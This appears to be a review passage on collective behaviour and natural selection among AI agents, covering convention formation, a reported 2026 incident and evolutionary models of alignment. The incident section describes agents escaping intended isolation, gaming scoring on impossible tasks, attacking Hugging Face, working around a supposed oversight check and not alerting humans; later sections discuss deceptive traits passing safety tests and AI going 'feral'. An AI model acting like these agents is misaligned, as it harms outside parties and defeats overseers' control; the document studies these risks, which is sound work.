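Whole populations nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this happened by the fifteenth round, and even populations of 200 agents reached agreement. The scoring did not reward agreement across the population, so the group clearly produced something that no member was trying to produce.

The populations also favoured particular letters even when individual agents seemed to have no preference. New copies of Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, yet M was much more likely to become the convention.

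The agents' early choices explain how this happened. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a single mismatch it nearly always switched. Neither pattern favoured M or Q. But agents that failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third game, 56 per cent of choices were M. Agents that chose the more common letter also got more matches, so its lead grew.

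Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased when its members are not. The agents' first choices were unbiased, but each copy reacted unevenly to two failures. A researcher could have found this by giving a single agent the right history. The group turned this small quirk into a strong preference, and without seeing the group, hardly anyone would have thought to look for the quirk.

The researchers also added agents that always gave the rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. An earlier experiment with people had found a tipping point of about 25 per cent. Among the models, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any of these agents. Human societies were a good guide to whether tipping points would exist, but not to where they would be. The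 letters carried no meaning, and agents might be less willing to change a convention about something they had been trained to care about.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed by accident. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to leave messages for others, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

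More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased model. Many agents had been stuck on tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for ways to pass anyway, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to find out how their work would be scored.

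The agents divided up the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. During the attack, agents specialised in separate "lanes", and other coordinators assigned newcomers to these lanes. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others that had little time left and would risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

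The agents also developed rules that let them claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A teammate with a spare copy looked at what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, although at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

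One of these customs spread much as the letters did in Ashery's experiment. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Another agent apparently had the same idea a few hours later, and its neighbours began to leave messages in its mailbox. Other agents then copied the idea.

Some agents refused to take part in particular actions. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked whether it could email a stranger for access to some data, and obeyed when a third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person). Such objections rarely changed what agents did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

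The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search it. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so the overall numbers are more reliable than the accounts of individual agents' goals.

### What the group added

Many of the agents discovered the message board while looking for ways to cheat, so they didn't get that aim from the group. But working together made them far more capable. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

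It also seems to have changed what individual agents were willing to do. On the morning of 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that a way in worked. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found an interest in the scoring in 97, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. If these figures are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for something they already wanted, and social motives were secondary.

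Even the cooperation may have come from training rather than from the group. Wijk and colleagues report that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but they didn't investigate whether this explains what happened. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the messages helped agents score well, training could have reinforced the use of these boards before July.

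Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same impossible tasks to agents working alone, to agents that can read messages but not send them, and to full groups. If agents working alone attacked outsiders as often as full groups did, the group would have added mostly skill and scale. If agents rarely attacked when alone but joined in once they saw others doing it, a safety test on single agents would be badly misleading.

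### A society of copies

Human groups have trouble getting people to contribute to a shared project, because anyone can enjoy the benefits while others do the work. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this problem among the agents. Several ended their own runs early to gather information for the group. One hesitated because it still had time left, came under pressure to keep its promise, and apparently went ahead. Agents that made this sacrifice often believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they gave up less than it seems, but they still did not compete like rival traders.

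A group of copies may also lack the disagreement that protects human societies. If each of 700 people involved in a crime had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. If every copy tends to reason like this, adding more copies hardly improves the chance that one will report a crime.

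The agents also shared a false belief that OpenAI would check how they had reached their answers, and hundreds of them worked for days to get around the nonexistent check. Human experts make collective mistakes too, especially when they have all read the same paper, as these agents had. But a scientific field usually includes people with different training who want to prove the others wrong. Nobody has yet measured how much of the agents' error came from being copies and how much came from telling each other the same thing.

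Steinhardt's advice to use a variety of AI systems might help here, but pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues suggest that varying model size alone isn't enough.

Markets and societies also rely on property, law and long memories, which AI agents have only if somebody provides them or the agents improvise them. The agents in July improvised ownership and vetoes within days, but no court enforced these rules, and an agent that ignored them faced little more than complaints. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. The messages remained, and a later wave of agents found the board and began signing their messages too.

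Developers can control some of these conditions far more easily than a government can control an economy. Fish and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 agent with no competitor reached the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it could keep notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased its notes between periods. No government can erase every trader's memory or decide which traders may see one another's prices. But developers have this control only while they know how their agents are communicating, and OpenAI's agents communicated even though OpenAI had intended them to have no contact.

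## Natural selection among AI systems

The argument from human evolution is based on an analogy between natural selection and the training of an AI system. But natural selection could also act on AI systems directly. People copy and alter some systems and stop using others. If this process meets the right conditions, it is literally natural selection, no matter how closely gradient descent resembles evolution. A developer could train a model to have exactly the intended goals and still lose customers to a rival whose model has worse goals.

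### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance, and differences in how fast variants spread. None of them requires genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives web browsers as an example of selection without genes. Users moved to browsers with features they liked, such as tabs and pop-up blockers, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

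AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, at least loosely. They vary, because companies sell different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. New models inherit traits from old ones by reusing their designs, data and sometimes their parameters. Some models gain users and imitators, while developers withdraw others.

What counts as an individual is less obvious among AI systems than among organisms. A thousand running copies of one model have the same parameters, so deleting the 500 that did worst leaves the model unchanged. Selection among copies matters only if they differ in something that lasts, such as their stored notes, or if developers train the next version on the successful runs. Otherwise selection acts on whole models and products, and there are far fewer of those than there are copies.

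The conditions also don't determine how strong selection is compared with deliberate redesign. An equation by George Price separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors each individual leaves, and bars mark averages. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change between individuals and their successors. Suppose two assistants have equal numbers of users, and one flatters people in 10 per cent of its replies and the other in 30 per cent. If use of the second grows by half while use of the first stays level, selection raises the average from 20 to 22 per cent. If both developers also train their next versions to flatter 5 percentage points less, the redesign more than offsets selection and the average falls to 17 per cent.

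### The argument that competition favours selfishness

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

The argument for the second premise is mostly economic. Companies that let AI agents make more decisions save money, and their rivals have to follow. A company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Hendrycks expects that the agents that spread over time will be those that deceive people, gain influence and avoid being switched off. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because other developers' agents would outcompete its own. If AI systems eventually design their successors,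 millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs has more offspring without planning to. By this definition, an AI that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly.

The definition makes the first premise easier to accept but less alarming. A translation program that puts translators out of work has spread at their expense, yet it may do nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. The conclusion that AI systems will be dangerous requires that deception and a drive for power also help them spread, and whether they do depends on who decides which systems spread.

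### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less like typical natural selection. In the typical case, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and changes are small and unplanned. AI companies borrow ideas from all their rivals, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and can partly predict what a change will do.

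Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which ones breed, and feral if they have escaped that control. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but people have mostly bred them to be friendly. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

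They also argue that fierce competition need not make products dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode standards.

Boudry and Friederich's examples show that competition can coexist with safety, but not that it usually will. The airline example is less reassuring for AI because passengers choose the airline and are also the people who die if it crashes, whereas someone who buys an AI agent may profit when it deceives somebody else. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since an accident can harm people who never chose the power station, but strict regulation helped to protect them. Boudry and Friederich themselves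 say the good outcome depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability laws.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfishness could evolve in feral AI systems, meaning ones that copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for money and computing power. This might happen by accident, or because somebody deliberately set up a contest for survival. They doubt that self-improvement alone would cause it, since an intelligent system would plan its successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. They recognise that such a system could plan for its own aims rather than ours, but they set that danger aside because natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

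### Many breeders and cleverer animals

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), they make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They think AI may soon move towards the second kind. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their main objections and answers them.

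One objection is that nobody centrally controls models whose parameters are public. Hobbyists, competitors and criminals can copy and change them, and may select for traits that the original developer tried to remove. Boudry replies that domestication usually had no central control either. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops, and because breeders want different things, their choices are less likely to converge on one selfish type. Boudry seems right about convergence, but one widely copied harmful type could still cause serious trouble.

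Another objection is that farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk yield, which didn't make the cattle harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other animals. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But chess computers are weak evidence about agents that, for example, run a business. Such an agent can raise its score by persuading the people who approve its plans and judge its results, while a chess program gains nothing by influencing its operators, because they can't affect its score.

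Müller and colleagues, like Steinhardt, use antibiotics as a comparison. They argue that unless containment of evolving AI is fully effective, it will favour systems that can get around it. Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised the paper by Müller and colleagues, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control. Such control would be hard to reconcile with releasing models' parameters to the public.

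### Traits that pass imperfect tests

Boudry and Friederich reject the argument that an AI might hide its selfishness to survive human selection. The AI would have to be selfish already, they say, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. To evolve, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

The simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) suggests that harmful traits could spread among AI models even if no model starts out selfish. It represents each model as a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is negative if the belief does harm, and a signal, which is its score on a safety test. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but scores well, even if no model intends to deceive.

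If ρ is the correlation between value and signal, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

With an uninformative test (ρ = 0), a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. With a correlation of 0.8, about 10 per cent still are.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups: beneficial ones, fairly neutral ones, and harmful ones that scored as well on average as the beneficial ones. When the harmful group supplied 10 per cent of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs, meaning those that do harm but score well, made up about 32 per cent at the end. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the other groups also contain a few deceptive beliefs. The result also depends on the assumption that the harmful and beneficial groups score equally well on average, because selection by score then removes neutral beliefs and lets both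 of the other groups spread.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Evaluators who became better at recognising harm reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value when used on its own. Combining both measures with random changes to the models' beliefs cut the deceptive share by about 9 points without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

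This partly answers Boudry and Friederich. People can control every act of reproduction and still breed a harmful trait if their test doesn't detect it. But the simulation has a fixed set of independent beliefs and mostly leaves out what happens when a harmful model causes a scandal and its developer investigates.

### Why a lineage might divide its choices

An agent's task can also conflict with a rule of conduct, as when someone asks an assistant to send a confidential document urgently. Brennan and colleagues model which ways of resolving such conflicts would spread. They consider a *lineage*, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either completes the task or follows the rule. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action leave m copies each, and the rest leave none.

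Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average.

Now let a share f of the copies choose the task. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

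log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

Setting the slope with respect to f to zero gives 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), so f = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage divides its copies 80 to 20, matching how often the environment rewards each action.

For example, take 1,000 copies, let m be 2, and suppose the environment rewards the task in eight of ten generations.

| Share choosing the task | Copies after ten generations |
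|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | about 6,900 |
| 95% | about 1,700 |
| 100% | 0 |

Yet each copy in the 80–20 lineage does worse than one that always chooses the task. It has a 68 per cent chance of earning a reward (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 per cent. The lineage gains because some copies survive whatever happens, much as an investor who spreads money across several companies can survive the failure of one.

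This result depends on the copies facing the same state. If each copy has a separate customer with separate wishes, the lineage grows fastest by always choosing the task. If the copies share the same state in half of all generations, the best share for the task is 88 per cent. If humans never reward the task in some situation, the best lineage never chooses it there, so the model doesn't imply that an assistant should break every rule now and then.

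### How good conduct wears away

An agent's designers rarely know how often people will reward each action, so Brennan and colleagues compare ways of choosing between actions. Designers might give the task and the rule fixed weights and let the agent add up what is at stake for each. But if the task carries any weight, the agent will break the rule for a valuable enough task, even where people never want it to.

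An agent can instead learn from how people have responded. If it has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task k times, it chooses the task with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession again, applied to mixed results. With enough experience, the agent's choices match people's rewards in every situation, which Brennan and colleagues call *socialization*. After 100 encounters in which people always rewarded conduct, the agent breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time.

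Suppose the developer then trains the agent further in a *sandbox*, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. After n encounters there, the chance that the agent breaks the rule is (n + 1)/(n + 102). This chance reaches one half only after 100 encounters, so the earlier training offers real protection. But an evaluator who checks one decision at each encounter will, more likely than not, see a violation within the first 12.

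The delay before the first violation grows only slowly with more socialization. After 1,000 encounters of good conduct, the agent needs another 1,000 in the sandbox before it breaks the rule half the time, but it will probably break it at least once within the first 37. The chance of a violation rises with each sandbox encounter, so the total risk grows roughly with the square of the number of encounters. If an evaluator watched 100 copies at once, the first violation would probably appear even sooner, within four encounters per copy.

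Forgetting removes most of the protection that training gives. If an agent moves its probability of breaking the rule a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment last rewarded, seven encounters in the sandbox are enough to make it break the rule at least half the time, however long people had trained it.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks that learned to predict which action would earn a reward. They looked at situations where people had never rewarded the task. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time after about 21 sandbox encounters with each situation. Networks that trained only on the latest result broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four encounters.

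Networks trained by reinforcement learning moved towards always taking whichever action earned a reward more often, rather than dividing their choices to match people's rewards. This is best for a single copy but fatal for a lineage whose copies all succeed or fail together. Ordinary training could therefore produce agents that later selection in the model would eliminate. With full replay of their history, these networks also kept following the rule in the sandbox, so good conduct doesn't depend on matching rewards exactly.

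Developers could also make it impossible for an agent to break a rule, and no later training would undo this. But they may be wrong about what people want. If people reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, the lineage dies out after 20 encounters on average. This harsh penalty for excessive caution comes from the assumption that copies making the unrewarded choice leave no successors. When Brennan and colleagues let cautious copies leave some successors, always following the rule could be the best strategy.

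It is still unclear whether language models behave like this. Brennan and colleagues propose testing this by training an open language model first on human judgments of conduct and then on tasks that reward only completion. If their model is a good guide to how language models behave, isolated violations should appear long before the agent's usual behaviour changes, so a test that measured only usual behaviour would detect the problem too late.

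### Human help as insurance

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when this would be true. In its model, an "aligned" copy uses some of its resources to help people, while a "self-directed" copy uses all of them to make more copies. Copies in a lineage share parameters and computers, so they may fail together, and people can restore some of them.

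A hypothetical example shows how helping people can make a lineage of AI systems grow faster. In nine generations out of ten, each self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and each aligned one leaves 1.5. In the tenth, all the copies fail, and people restore every aligned copy but only a tenth of the others. Over ten generations, a purely self-directed lineage grows 51-fold and a purely aligned one 38-fold. A lineage that is half of each in every generation grows about 85-fold, because it grows faster than the aligned lineage before the failure and loses a smaller share of its copies than the self-directed one when the failure comes.

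Now suppose people can't tell the copies apart and restore 55 per cent of each kind. The self-directed lineage grows about 280-fold and the mixed one still only 85-fold, so helping people is no longer an advantage. Lo and Zhao find that when restoration is the only help people give, selection favours no alignment unless people choose accurately enough which copies to restore. It also favours none if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves.

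Both conditions can fail over time. AI systems may invest in their own recovery, or become so numerous that there isn't enough human help for them all. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Even when some alignment survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking. However, Lo and Zhao find that if AI systems can't recover without people, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions this prevents them from eliminating humanity.

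Punishing self-directed systems helps only within limits. Weak penalties don't change which behaviour spreads. Strong penalties can favour systems that merely look aligned or that avoid control when evaluators make mistakes. If people later remove the restrictions, selection again favours whatever spreads fastest.

### From models to markets

These models can't show that the market for AI satisfies their assumptions. In particular, the results of Brennan and colleagues and of Lo and Zhao concern growth over many generations, but a race between companies may be decided in a few. In the 80–20 example, the lineage that always chooses the task has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five generations. If it does, and m is 2, it will have grown 32-fold, compared with about 10-fold for the lineage that divides its copies. A company with such a lead might buy its rivals or change the rules before its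 lineage died out, which the models don't account for.

Brennan and colleagues also treat the source of rewards as fixed. They acknowledge that their model leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators and agents that ask for clarification instead of choosing between the task and the rule. In real markets, the customer who pays for an agent, the regulator who can ban it and the stranger it harms may all want different things, and a single number for how often "humans" reward an action doesn't show whose wishes count.

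The penalties in real markets are also uncertain. A customer who dislikes one reply may complain but keep paying, while one disaster may lead a government to withdraw a whole family of models. Selection among copies can therefore favour different behaviour from selection among companies, and none of these researchers has measured which is stronger.

Based on Price's equation, researchers could test successive versions of many models for traits such as flattery or rule-breaking, and record how use of each version grew. If worse-behaved models consistently gained users faster, that would support Hendrycks's claim about competition. If developers also removed more bad behaviour from each new version than competition added, Boudry and Friederich would be right that people were still selectively breeding the models. The results would not cover traits that the tests missed.
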